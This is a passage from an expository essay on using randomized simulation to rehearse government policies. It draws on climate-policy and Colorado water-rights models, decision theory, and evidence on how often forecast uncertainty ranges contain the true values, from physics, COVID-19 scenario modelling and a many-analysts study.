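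They began their list at a four-day workshop with researchers from several disciplines. They then searched the literature in psychology, economics, sociology, law, political science and engineering for evidence on each proposed feedback, and kept eight. The resulting model divides the population into supporters of climate policy, opponents and people who are neutral. Its social and political parameters include:

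- **Network homophily:** how much people mix with those who already share their opinion.
- **Persuasive force:** how strongly people move towards the opinions around them.
- **Status quo bias:** how large a majority must be before the government changes policy, and how slowly the change then comes.
- **Political interest feedback:** whether past changes make further change easier, because new industries lobby for it, or harder, because threatened industries fight back.
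- **Lag time:** how many years the rest of the world takes to follow the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Climate policy itself is a single number, an effective price on carbon.

Moore and colleagues used published estimates where they existed. For the effect of warming on emissions, for example, they took a central estimate of a 3.1% fall per degree, with bounds of a 10.2% fall and a 0.1% rise. For status quo bias and several other parameters, the literature had only verbal descriptions, so they had to devise their own equations. This takes a good deal of judgement, because many different equations could express the idea that political institutions resist change, and drawing random parameter values for one equation doesn't test the others.

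They then used data to narrow the ranges. They ran the relevant parts of the model 20,000 times from 2013 onwards, drawing new values for nine parameters each time, and compared the results with opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine OECD countries up to 2020. They gave more weight to combinations that came closer to the record. They also fitted two parameters to estimates of how Sweden's carbon price had affected its emissions. Simulations in which people mix mostly with those who agree with them and change their minds slowly fit the opinion data better. The data narrowed the political parameters less, but gave some evidence of status quo bias.

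To check the fit, Moore and colleagues left out one year at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error was about $2.50 for the carbon price and 5.4 percentage points for the share of people who did not support climate policy. This is a fairly easy test, because filling in one year of an eight-year record is much easier than simulating eighty years of politics.

They then ran the model 100,000 times, with each run covering 2020 to 2100. For each run, they drew the eleven fitted parameters from their weighted distributions and eleven more from ranges, weighting all values in a range equally for all but one of those eleven. A clustering program sorted the runs into five groups with similar paths of policy and emissions.

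| Group | Share of runs | Average warming by the 2090s | Typical parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Close to the overall average |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | High persuasive force, short lag time, effective technology |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Weak technology that improves little with use |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Low persuasive force, high status quo bias |
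| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | High network homophily, low persuasive force, high status quo bias |

The warming figures are relative to 1880–1910. Opinion dynamics, the responsiveness of political institutions, technology and people's perception of the changing climate were among the main reasons the runs differed. Individual behaviour parameters, such as how readily people copy their neighbours' green habits, did little to separate the groups. In UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Moore adds that small changes in the political system's responsiveness can sometimes shift the whole emissions path.

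This is good evidence that planners can write at least some political uncertainty as parameters. Even a seemingly qualitative factor like status quo bias is a number with a range in the model, and it helps to explain the results. But the carbon price is an output of Moore and colleagues' model, not a plan they were testing, so the study doesn't show whether a plan rehearsed in the model would work in reality.

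Each parameter also keeps the same value for all eighty years of a run. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that political institutions could evolve or be reformed during that time, and that they did not explore this.

None of the five average paths keeps warming to 1.5 °C. Moore and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because every energy-system scenario that meets the target relies on widespread use of technology that removes greenhouse gases from the air, and their model doesn't include it. More runs would not have corrected this omission. A reader who treated the 100,000 runs as the full range of futures might conclude that politics and public opinion had put the target out of reach, when the missing technology was part of the reason.

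### Water rights in the Colorado basin

Some institutions are easier to write down because the law already specifies many of their rules. In the western United States, water rights follow prior appropriation, under which the holder of the oldest right takes its full share of a river before the next holder takes any. The state of Colorado's simulator, StateMod, applies this rule month by month. For the part of the Upper Colorado basin inside the state, it represents more than 400 ditches, tunnels and other structures individually and combines smaller structures into 65 groups.

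Hadjimichael, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios for Diverse Stakeholder Interests*, used StateMod to find out which users would run short of water under changed conditions. They varied 14 factors, including these:

| Factor | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Average river flow in dry years | About 0.73 to 1.37 times the recent value | Chosen with the other flow ranges to go beyond both the historical record and climate projections |
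| Timing of snowmelt | 0 to 60 days earlier | Evidence that warming and dust on the snow bring the peak flow forward by weeks |
| Demand from farms, from cities and industry, and for export across the mountains | 0.5 to 1.5 times the current value, drawn separately for each | Conflicting forecasts of growth and decline |
| Reservoir capacity | 0.8 to 1.0 times the current value | Research on the build-up of sediment |
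| Shoshone Power Plant | Operating or closed | Closures in 2007 and 2019 |
| Water for endangered fish | Current priority or first priority | A possible change in the law |

The last two factors are institutional, and each is a switch with two positions. One sets whether the Shoshone hydroelectric plant claims its water. The plant has a 1902 right to about 68% of the median flow at its location. When it claims this water, upstream users with newer rights generally have to stop taking water or replace what they take. But a right holds only while its owner puts the water to beneficial use, so if the old plant breaks down, its claim lapses and water becomes available to other users along much of the river.

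Hadjimichael and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations of the 14 factors and generated ten 105-year sequences of river flow for each, which made 10,000 runs. They treated all values in a range as equally likely and all the factors as independent, but acknowledged that neither assumption is probably true. They wanted to find the combinations that cause trouble, and left estimating how likely those combinations are for later.

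Water users fared very differently. An irrigator with one of the oldest rights had worse shortages than in the historical record in 80 to 90% of the simulated worlds. Hadjimichael and colleagues also counted the worlds in which a user kept shortages below 10% of demand in more than 80% of years. An irrigator with a right of middling age met this standard in 16% of the worlds, and one with a newer right met it in 60%. Legal priority is little help on a small tributary that runs dry, while a newer user on the main river may still have water. A tunnel that carries water to the other side of the mountains almost never met even a looser standard once demand had grown by more than 20%.

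A planner using a single forecast, or a single figure for all of agriculture, would have missed these differences. The study is therefore a strong example of what randomized rehearsal can do when the institution has written rules and a state agency has recorded them for decades.

Hadjimichael and colleagues name snowmelt, river flow and demand as the most important factors for particular users. Neither legal switch is among them, but they still conclude that water rights are fundamental to who suffers shortages. The two findings are compatible because most of the law was part of the simulator's fixed structure. For example, the rule that older rights come first was the same in all 10,000 runs.

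The simulation also did not let anyone buy water rights. Hadjimichael and colleagues point out that large cities could do so in reality. They also note that some of the simulated shortages occur because a user's demand has outgrown its legal right, even though the river has water. The analysts had considered water-rights purchases and left them out, so this omission is at least easy to correct.

### Drawing the structure at random

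Both studies suggest how to represent an unknown structure with parameters. A switch can turn a legal rule on or off, and setting the strength of a causal link to zero removes the link. When Moore and colleagues varied the effect of perceived weather on opinion, even a very small effect produced markedly different behaviour from no effect. Their political interest feedback can also change sign, so one parameter covers two opposing theories of how industries react to a new policy.

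A planner can go further and write several complete models, then draw one at random for each simulated world. If there are $K$ models and model $m$ has weight $q_m$, the average result of plan $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{m=1}^{K}q_m\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi_m\sim p_m}\big[J_m(\pi,\xi_m)\big],$$

where $\xi_m$ stands for the parameters of model $m$, $p_m$ is the distribution from which the program draws them, and $J_m(\pi,\xi_m)$ is the plan's result in that world. Mathematically, the model number $m$ is just one more parameter.

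A strict version of the filter rule sets high fines from the first day, and a gradual version starts with lower fines that rise over time. The invented figures below are the average tonnes removed per year under three models of what decides the outcome.

| Model | Strict rule | Gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors enforce the rule | 7,000 | 5,500 |
| Industry goes to court, and the judges block only the strict rule | 0 | 5,500 |
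| Inspectors make informal deals | 2,000 | 3,000 |

In a simulator with only the enforcement model, the strict rule looks better, and may still look better however widely the planner varies compliance. With equal weight on all three models, the strict rule removes 3,000 tonnes on average and the gradual rule removes about 4,670. Varying the model structure therefore reverses the choice, without anyone having to know in advance which model is right.

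The answer still depends on the weights. If the court and informal-deal models share the remaining weight equally, the strict rule is the better choice once enforcement has more than about 68%. Compliance records from earlier rules might help set the range for $c$, but it is hard to see what records would show whether the weight on enforcement should be 60% or 75%. Planners can at least report the threshold and let people debate whether the weight should be above or below it.

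The number of possible models also doubles with each yes-or-no question about structure, so ten questions produce 1,024 models and twenty produce more than a million. The guarantee that Chen and colleagues proved for domain randomization weakens as the number of possible worlds grows, and every added model needs its own equations and data. Bankes accepts that analysts cannot examine every plausible model but argues that they can still learn from examining several.

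Randomizing the structure of the model is a good reply to the objection that politics has no agreed equations, provided each side can write its theory as a program. But randomization can only draw from models that somebody has written. A program could also connect the listed variables at random, producing causal links that nobody had proposed, but it would still have no variable for the number of rented filters.

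### Knight, Savage and the unlisted possibility

Economists and decision theorists have worked on this problem for a century. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A business decision is often too unlike earlier ones for anyone to calculate its odds. Hadjimichael and colleagues cite Knight's book as one source of the idea of deep uncertainty.

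A planner can write that compliance will be between 50 and 90% without knowing how often each value occurs, so Knight's distinction weakens the listing premise less than people sometimes suppose. The difficulty arises when someone reads the results as probabilities. Warming stayed below 2 °C in 28% of the runs by Moore and colleagues, who describe this as a substantial probability of meeting that target. But the figure depends partly on the ranges of ten parameters for which they gave every value equal weight. Different ranges could change the percentage without any change in what is known about the world.

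The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possible state of the world. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) sets out the standard theory of how a rational person chooses under uncertainty. The person lists all possible states of the world, works out what each action would lead to in each state, and picks the action with the best average result. Savage compared this to the proverb "look before you leap" and thought it absurd to follow the proverb to its limit. In practice, people reason about what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions in which one state combines many that differ in detail.

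A simulator is a small world in Savage's sense. In the filter example, the state "the factory complies" lumps together a factory that runs its filter all year and one that rents a filter for a day. The difference doesn't matter if the planner's goal is a full set of inspection certificates, but a planner who wants clean air can have the right figure for compliance and still make the wrong decision. Savage could not formulate a rule for choosing a suitable small world and believed the choice was a matter of judgement and experience.

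Robot simulators are small worlds too. They use one friction coefficient to represent countless arrangements of molecules, and robots trained in them still work. But roboticists can check this simplification on a real robot, while a planner can check their own only by introducing the regulation, perhaps in one region first if the law allows.

More recently, researchers on unawareness have studied what happens when a list grows. In a 2013 paper on what they call reverse Bayesianism, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø define a state of the world by which consequence each action would have. If the government can either introduce the rule or do nothing, and the air will be either clean or dirty, there are $2^2=4$ states. In one, the air is clean with the rule and dirty without it.

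Now suppose the government discovers a third possible consequence, such as a court ruling that it has no power to regulate the industry. This adds five new states to the original four, for a total of $3^2=9$. If the government instead discovers a new action, such as a tax, each of the four original states splits in two according to what the tax would do, giving $2^3=8$ states.

Karni and Vierø derive a rule for updating beliefs after such a discovery. If state $s$ was twice as likely as state $t$ before a new consequence came to light, it remains twice as likely afterwards:

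$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(s)}{p_{\text{new}}(t)}=\frac{p_{\text{old}}(s)}{p_{\text{old}}(t)}.$$

Planners can keep the relative weights of the old simulated worlds after a surprise, so their earlier work need not all be wasted. But the rule doesn't determine how much weight the new states should have, and it applies only after the discovery. It also covers only beliefs, and the best plan for the four old states may be a poor one for the nine.

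In later work, Karni and Vierø model people who suspect that they are unaware of something. Such a person can reserve some probability for "a consequence I cannot describe". This makes sense for a decision made on paper, where a planner might hold money back in response. But a simulator needs an equation for what happens next, and no one can write an equation for a consequence they cannot describe.

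### Random shocks as a stand-in

OpenAI's team used random forces to stand in for the physics missing from the robot hand's simulator. A planner could similarly add random shocks to compliance, costs or emissions.

The simplest shock adds a random number of tonnes to the factories' emissions. In some simulated worlds, the air will then be as dirty as if factories were renting filters for inspection days, but the shock doesn't simulate the renting itself. Suppose the plan responds to dirty air by increasing inspections. This works in the simulator, where more inspections lead to more working filters. In reality, more inspections bring the rental company more customers, and the air stays dirty.

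The robot hand's disturbances were more sophisticated than this, because they depended on what the hand and cube were doing. A planner could copy the idea with a random function. Let $x_t$ be the listed variables at time $t$, such as emissions and recorded compliance, and let $a_t$ be the planner's action. The simulator's usual equation $f$ then has a random addition $g$, which the program draws afresh for each world:

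$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)+g(x_t,a_t).$$

In some of these worlds, $g$ happens to cancel the benefit of extra inspections. Training on them can produce a plan that includes checking whether inspections are improving the air and, if they aren't, trying something else, such as permanent sensors on the chimneys. That plan would be partly prepared for the rental company, even though nobody had thought of one.

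How far this goes depends on what the missing actor does. Let $z_t$ be the number of filters available for rent. The real system is

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,a_t)+h(x_t,a_t,z_t),\qquad z_{t+1}=k(z_t,x_t,a_t),$$

where $h$ is the effect of the rental business on the listed variables and $k$ describes how the business grows. If $z$ stays constant, or follows directly from the number of inspections, a function like $g$ can in principle imitate $h$. If the business grows with its own past profits, $g$ would need a memory as well. A programmer could give it one, but the number of possible functions would then become enormous, and very few would resemble anything a company might do.

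A function of this kind cannot add an outcome that the simulator does not record. If the rented filters injure workers and the resulting scandal brings down the minister, a simulator that tracks only emissions and compliance will record none of this. A shock also cannot give the planner a new action. The plan can switch to chimney sensors only if someone has already included them among the available actions.

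Random shocks are therefore most useful where everything that matters passes through a few known channels, such as force in the case of the robot hand. Water allocation comes fairly close to meeting this condition. StateMod tracks water in the river, so an unexpected new factory would affect other users mainly through how much water it took, where, and with what priority. A random extra demand could stand in for the factory reasonably well. A new treaty between states that rewrote the order of rights would be much harder to imitate, because shuffling hundreds of rights at random would mostly produce legal systems that nobody would propose.

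The missing technology in the climate model falls somewhere in between. Moore and colleagues could have represented greenhouse gas removal by subtracting a random amount from emissions, and the effect on temperature might have been about right. But the prospect of later removal could also weaken public support for a carbon price today, which the subtraction would not capture.

Planners could measure how well random shocks substitute for missing actors without waiting for a real reform. They could take a simulator that includes lobbyists, replace the lobbyists with random shocks, and choose the best plan in this reduced version. They could then run that plan in the full simulator and compare it with the best plan there. If the two did about equally well for many different replacements, the case for shocks would be much stronger, at least for missing actors similar to the ones replaced.

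Shocks must also affect plans differently to help us choose between them. A shock that lowers every plan's result by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. Shocks favour plans with some slack, such as a reserve in the budget or a gradual introduction, because these absorb bad luck better. Slack often, but not always, helps against unlisted events too. For example, a gradual introduction protects the filter rule against a sudden rise in costs but gives the rental company two years to build up its stock.

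## Whether the ranges contain the real values

The planner in the filter example expects between 50 and 90% of the factories to comply. If the true share is 35%, the coverage premise is false, because no simulated world has a compliance rate that low. People in many fields have recorded ranges like this and later learned the true values, so we can check how often such ranges contain them.

### Physical constants and energy demand

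Robot simulators take their equations from physics, where researchers have tested whether reported uncertainties are accurate. Physicists report a measured value with a standard deviation, which expresses how far off the value might be. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared old measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later ones and counted how often the new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations. If the reported uncertainties were right and the errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about 2% of the time. It happened between 10 and 40% of the time, according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*.

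Part of the difficulty is that an instrument can have a fault that repeated measurements do not reveal, so physicists have to judge how large such an error might be. Henrion and Fischhoff compare these judgments to the overconfidence that psychologists find in other people. When psychologists ask experts or members of the public for ranges that should contain the truth 98% of the time, the ranges typically miss it 20 to 45% of the time.

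Physicists have since removed the uncertainty in a few constants by defining their values exactly. *Physical Constants* (Robinson and Zyla, 2026) notes that this is now true of the Planck constant and the charge of the electron, as it already was of the speed of light. A planner can likewise set the size of a fine, but not the share of factories that will obey the rule.

Forecasts about society have done worse than measurements in physics. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe the errors with a simple model. Let $x$ be the distance between the forecast and the truth, divided by the standard deviation that the forecaster reported, and let $t$ be the true standard deviation divided by the reported one. Honest and accurate forecasters would have $t=1$. The model instead lets $t$ vary from case to case:

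$$x=t\,z_1,\qquad t=1+u\,|z_2|,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent draws from the standard bell curve and $u$ measures how overconfident a field tends to be. The last column of the table follows from this formula.

| Kind of estimate | $u$ | Chance that the truth is more than two reported standard deviations away | Widening needed for a true 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 0 | 5% | None |
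| Physical and environmental measurements | About 1 | About 25% | About 2 times |
| Projections of population and energy use | About 3 | Almost 50% | About 4 times |

If forecasts of compliance were as overconfident as forecasts of energy use, the planner would have to make the range of 50 to 90% four times as wide. It would then run from below zero to above 100%, so it would include every possible share and give the planner no information about compliance.

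The energy figures come from nearly 400 projections of demand in 1990, which the US Department of Energy published during the 1980s with low, middle and high values. The department did not say how likely the real value was to fall between the low and high values, so the analysts assumed a probability of 68%, and the measured overconfidence depends partly on that assumption. The projections from 1987 were generally more accurate than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the errors were just as large relative to the ranges and the forecasters were still just as overconfident.

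### The pandemic scenarios

The COVID-19 pandemic provides a more recent record that involves both biology and human behaviour. Between February 2021 and November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a collaboration of academic and government modellers, released 14 rounds of projections of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. In nearly every round, the organizers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spreads, and combined a low and a high value for each to make four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then used their own models to project the scenarios 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

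Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, checked how often the real value fell between the low and high values. They had enough data to check 19 pairs, and 14 contained the real value. Where a pair specified vaccination week by week, they counted it as a success if the real value fell between the two in at least half of the weeks.

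Their results look rather different when sorted by subject:

| Subject of the range | Ranges checked | Ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Biology: how easily variants spread, how severe they are, how fast immunity fades | 8 | 8 |
| How many people would be vaccinated | 11 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and vaccination depended on supply as well as on people's choices. The biological ranges also had an easier test, since Howerton and colleagues compared them with published estimates, which are themselves uncertain. One estimate of how easily the Delta variant spreads lies above the hub's range. Still, the difference is in the direction a sceptic about social parameters would expect. The table omits the most institutional ranges, those for distancing rules and similar restrictions, because Howerton and colleagues had no suitable data to check them.

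New variants that the scenarios had not anticipated invalidated 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks after the projections began. From round 13 onwards, the organizers included a hypothetical variant that could evade immunity, and no later variant invalidated those rounds. In this encouraging example, a general scenario covered possibilities that nobody could describe exactly.

Projections could be wrong even when the ranges contained the real values. In round 6, the ranges for vaccination and for Delta's ability to spread both did, yet the projections missed the timing and size of the Delta wave. The hub's results were worst in that period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people who changed their behaviour when cases fell in early summer. The two rounds on the first Omicron wave went much better. All four ranges,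 which the organizers chose with the help of early data from South Africa, contained the real values, and people's behaviour was fairly stable over the three months.

Each team also gave ranges, including a 95% range, which should have contained the actual number of cases, admissions or deaths 95% of the time. A typical team's 95% range contained the actual number only about 40% of the time. The one from the hub's combined projection contained it 78 to 80% of the time.

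Much of this improvement comes from how the hub combined the models. It averaged their probabilities, after leaving out the highest and lowest values, to keep the different possibilities in the result, so disagreement between the models made the combined range wider. Averaging the limits of the ranges can lose those possibilities. If one model projects 100 to 120 deaths and another 200 to 220, the averaged limits are 150 to 170, a range that overlaps neither projection. A planner who draws one of several models at random for each simulated world would keep disagreement in the same way as the hub.

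### A simulator with 940 parameters

The hub varied two things at a time. Outside researchers later varied more in CovidSim, the program that epidemiologists at Imperial College London used to advise the British government in March 2020. They tried varying 60 of its 940 input parameters, partly on the advice of the Imperial team, and kept the 19 that had some influence on the predicted deaths. They based each range on data or expert opinion, treated all values in it as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. In both scenarios, the government closed schools and restricted contact when intensive care admissions rose above one threshold, and lifted these measures when admissions fell below another.

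The ranges were modest, with standard deviations averaging about a fifth of the parameter's mean. The predicted deaths varied two to three times as much, relative to their mean. For the stricter scenario, the Imperial team had originally made a single prediction of 8,700 deaths. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost double that, and a few runs produced five or six times as many.

Even this spread did not capture the recorded deaths well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few. The other came closer, but in both scenarios the simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the real one had begun earlier than the Imperial team assumed. The researchers had also fixed the infectiousness of the virus and the thresholds for restrictions within each scenario. Much of the error therefore seems to have come from factors outside the 19 ranges, and widening those ranges would have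 been an odd way to correct it. However, the Imperial team had wanted to show that Britain needed several measures at once, and had not claimed that its figures would match the deaths of the following months.

In the CovidSim test, just three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and about two thirds in the other: how much social distancing reduces contact, how long people with symptoms take to start isolating, and how long an infected person takes to become infectious. So a planner using randomized rehearsal may need only a few accurate ranges, even in a simulator with hundreds of parameters. But two of the three concern the behaviour of people and authorities, and the hub's experience with vaccination suggests that such ranges are harder to get right. The researchers also left 880 parameters at their standard values, so the test can't rule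 out that some of those matter too.

### Seventy-three teams and one data set

Planners often take a range from published research, as Moore and colleagues did for several parameters of their climate policy model. A published estimate usually comes with a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance variation in the data but not for the possibility that other competent researchers would have analysed the same data differently.

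In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues measured how much this matters. They gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. Each team designed its own statistical models and submitted its plan before running them. Everyone who finished would be a co-author whatever they found, so nobody had a reason to prefer a striking result.

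The teams produced 1,253 numerical estimates. With every team given equal weight, about a quarter of the estimates were clearly negative, 17% were clearly positive, and the rest were not distinguishable from zero. The teams also gave 89 verdicts on the hypothesis, with some teams giving separate verdicts for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54 verdicts, supported it in 23, and declared it untestable with these data in 12.

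An interval that lies entirely below zero and one that lies entirely above it cannot both contain the same number. If all the teams were estimating one true effect, at least 17% of the 95% intervals missed it, whatever its value. A planner couldn't have avoided those intervals by choosing better-qualified researchers, since expertise and prior beliefs explained almost none of the differences among the estimates. Breznau and colleagues also recorded 107 analytical decisions the teams made, but still could not explain 95% of the variation in the estimates.

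In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* (2023), Engzell objects that there was no single true effect to find. The data contained two measures of immigration and six of support for social policies, and the teams chose different countries and years, so they were asking different questions and their answers should differ. He adds that most estimates were close to zero, in line with the earlier study the teams had first reproduced, and that much of the variation was between results from the same team. In their *Reply to Engzell* (2023), Breznau and Rinke agree that researchers need to specify hypotheses more carefully, but say they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers receive a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

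Engzell's objection makes the results less alarming for social science but doesn't help the planner much. A simulator needs one number for the effect of immigration on support for, say, unemployment benefits over the next ten years, and none of the 1,253 models estimated exactly that. The planner has to decide which models come close, and a range taken from a single team's interval would leave out most of the uncertainty in that decision.

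### The chance that every range holds

The ranges for all the important parameters have to contain the true values at once. Suppose there are $n$ such parameters, each range has a probability $q$ of containing the true value, and the errors are independent. The probability that all the ranges contain the true values is then $q^n$.

| Chance that each range holds | All of 10 hold | All of 20 hold |
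|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 11% | 1% |

For a 90% chance that all twenty ranges contain the real values, each range would need about a 99.5% chance of containing its value, a reliability physicists have not achieved when estimating constants of nature.

The odds improve if only a few of the parameters matter. If three of the twenty do, the chance that all three ranges contain the real values is 73% with 90% ranges and 51% with 80% ranges. A real value that falls just outside its range may also do little harm.

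Errors often have a common cause. An analyst with too much faith in the government, for example, will probably overestimate compliance and underestimate delays. Correlated errors make it more likely that all the ranges hold, and much more likely that they all fail. In the extreme case, ten 90% ranges either all hold or all fail. One range in ten still misses on average, but all ten hold 90% of the time, compared with 35% if the errors are independent. All ten also fail 10% of the time, whereas with independent errors the chance of three or more failures is about 7% and the chance of ten is negligible.

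Errors can also offset each other. If two suppliers share a market, overestimating one's sales means underestimating the other's. The chance that all ten ranges contain the real values can then fall below 35%, and in principle to zero.

The true values can be correlated too, even if the analyst makes no systematic mistake. Suppose distrust of the government would lower compliance, increase lawsuits, delay payments, slow inspections and discourage people from reporting violations. In a country with very low trust, all five parameters might be in the worst fifth of their ranges. If the program draws each parameter independently, this happens in only one simulated world out of 3,125. If trust determines all five, it could happen in as many as one in five. The ranges would contain every true value, but the plan would be trained on almost no worlds like the real one. A better simulator would draw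 a level of trust first and then choose the five values to match it. To build one, the planner would have to know about the common cause and have some idea how strong it is.

### Where the limits come from

Direct measurement is the most reliable way to set a range if the quantity already exists. A ministry can measure current emissions or count how many months its last ten court cases took. It can't measure compliance with a rule it hasn't introduced, and people may respond to the new rule differently than they did to an old one.

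Planners who can't measure a parameter can fit it to past events, as Moore and colleagues did, but quite different values may fit equally well. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, tried several sets of assumptions in an epidemic model. Many produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but implied very different numbers of people infected or immune. Koenen and colleagues varied only four parameters, so they regard these differences as a lower bound.

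The filter rule has the same problem. If an earlier version of the rule removed 4,000 tonnes of pollution a year, half of the 1,000 factories may have run their filters all year, or all of them may have run them half the time. Both fit the record exactly. A campaign to persuade more factories to install filters could remove another 4,000 tonnes in the first case and nothing in the second.

Expert judgement can fill the gaps, but it is prone to the overconfidence already described. Some modellers prefer not to express such guesses as probability distributions. In *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, the modellers decided against drawing uncertain parameters at random because the result would give a misleading sense of precision. They instead compared vaccination strategies across a range of epidemic scenarios, and separately checked how sensitive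 the results were to particular parameters. With this approach, the scenarios still have to include something close to what will happen.

Roboticists can also adjust their ranges by trial and error on the robot, as OpenAI's team did for the block. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) automates this process with a program that selects a distribution for the parameters, trains a control policy on it, tests the policy in the target environment, and uses the score to select a better distribution.

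They tested this on two simulated walking machines, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Compared with default settings, the tuned distributions raised performance by an average of 102% for one machine and 80% for the other. The smallest improvements across five repetitions were 28% and 19%, respectively. So the choice of ranges matters a great deal. Feedback from the target can correct a poor first choice, but a one-off reform can't provide that feedback in advance.

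Leibovich and colleagues offer an easier check that doesn't require running the new control policy on a real robot. They collected camera images from a real robot arm set up to lift a small cube, and fed them into networks trained on simulated images. If a network's internal activity looked unlike anything simulated images had produced, the real world probably lay outside that network's training ranges. The check was unreliable alone, but combining it with each policy's simulated score gave a better ranking of more than 60 policies.

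A planner could run a similar test by checking whether last year's court delays and inspection results would look unusual among the simulated ones. If so, the ranges need revising. Otherwise, the planner has some evidence that the simulator covers the situation before the reform, but not yet the situation after it.

Planners can also widen each range until the plan fails, much as the automatic procedure for the Rubik's cube hand did. Suppose the filter plan stays within its budget as long as at least 40% of factories comply. The range from 40 to 100% then shows what the plan can tolerate, not how many factories are likely to comply. A plan with a larger budget would have a wider range even with the same factories. The result is still useful because planners only have to judge from the available evidence whether compliance could fall below 40%, instead of guessing its lowest plausible value.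 This is harder when several parameters vary together, since a plan that can cope with either 40% compliance or a two-year lawsuit may not cope with both.

### Whether better forecasters would help

Some people do give reliable probabilities. Weather forecasters are the standard example, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute their success to making many similar forecasts and learning the results quickly. Doctors have also estimated patients' chances of survival reasonably well, although they don't routinely put numbers on them. Financial analysts get plenty of feedback too, but they overestimated company earnings growth by a wide margin, so feedback may not be enough where other pressures affect the forecast.

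Government officials more closely resemble the people who would set ranges for a political simulator. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, despite strong incentives to be accurate, and were especially prone to false positives. Friedman concludes that these flaws appear correctable, which is a good reason to train and test anyone who supplies ranges.

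The correction works best for questions that resemble earlier ones. If an official's 90% ranges have contained the real value 70% of the time over two hundred judgements, a planner can widen the next range accordingly. For a country's first carbon tax, there may be no comparable judgements, and the official's record on troop movements or election results is weak evidence of how far to widen their ranges for tax compliance.

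An AI forecaster could quickly produce ranges for hundreds of parameters. It could also establish a record by answering thousands of past questions, provided its training data did not already contain the answers. But the energy forecasts show that a forecaster can become more accurate while remaining just as overconfident, so accuracy on yes-or-no questions would not settle whether the AI's ranges are wide enough. Someone would have to count how often the ranges contain the real values and how often several ranges miss together. The second count matters more if a single AI system supplies every range in a simulator, because one mistaken assumption about how governments behave could affect all of them.

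## People and institutions that respond to the plan

Friction stays the same when a robot relies on it, but compliance with a rule can change in response to a government's plan. If the government expects 70% of factories to comply with its filter rule and therefore hires fewer inspectors, compliance may fall as a result. That would violate the independence premise, which is that the plan does not change the parameters. Even ranges that contain the real values can then lead to the wrong plan.

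### A campaign of letters

Suppose an organization sends letters inviting people to join a scheme. Each letter costs 1 and each acceptance is worth 100. Earlier campaigns suggest that 2 to 6% of recipients will accept, so a letter brings in 2 to 6 on average, for a net gain of 1 to 5. In every simulated world, the best plan is to send a letter to every available address.

In reality, people pay less attention to an invitation that everyone else has also received. If the organization sends $n$ letters, the acceptance rate and the net gain are

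$$r(n)=\frac{0.04}{1+n/1000},\qquad G(n)=100\,n\,r(n)-n.$$

| Letters | Real acceptance rate | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% | 264 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.3% | 667 |
| 3,000 | 1.0% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | −6,364 |

The best campaign size is 1,000. The real rate lies inside the planner's range for every campaign up to that size, so the planner's error comes from assuming that the rate will stay there as the campaign grows, not from poor coverage.

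Widening the range doesn't help. If the planner draws rates evenly from 0.5 to 6%, letters lose money in the worlds where the rate is below 1%. But the average rate is 3.25%, so each additional letter still gains 2.25 on average, and sending more still does better in rehearsal. The simulator now includes low acceptance rates, but they are just as likely for small campaigns as for large ones.

### The Lucas critique

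Macroeconomists had a similar problem in the 1970s. They used past data to estimate equations for how households and firms behave, then used those equations to simulate new government policies. Robert Lucas (1976) objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people's decisions depend on what they expect the government to do, so equations estimated under old policies may not hold under a new one.

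One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. The economists Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how such measures affect investment, implicitly treating every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to stimulate a weak economy offers the credit for a limited time, so that firms buy now instead of later.

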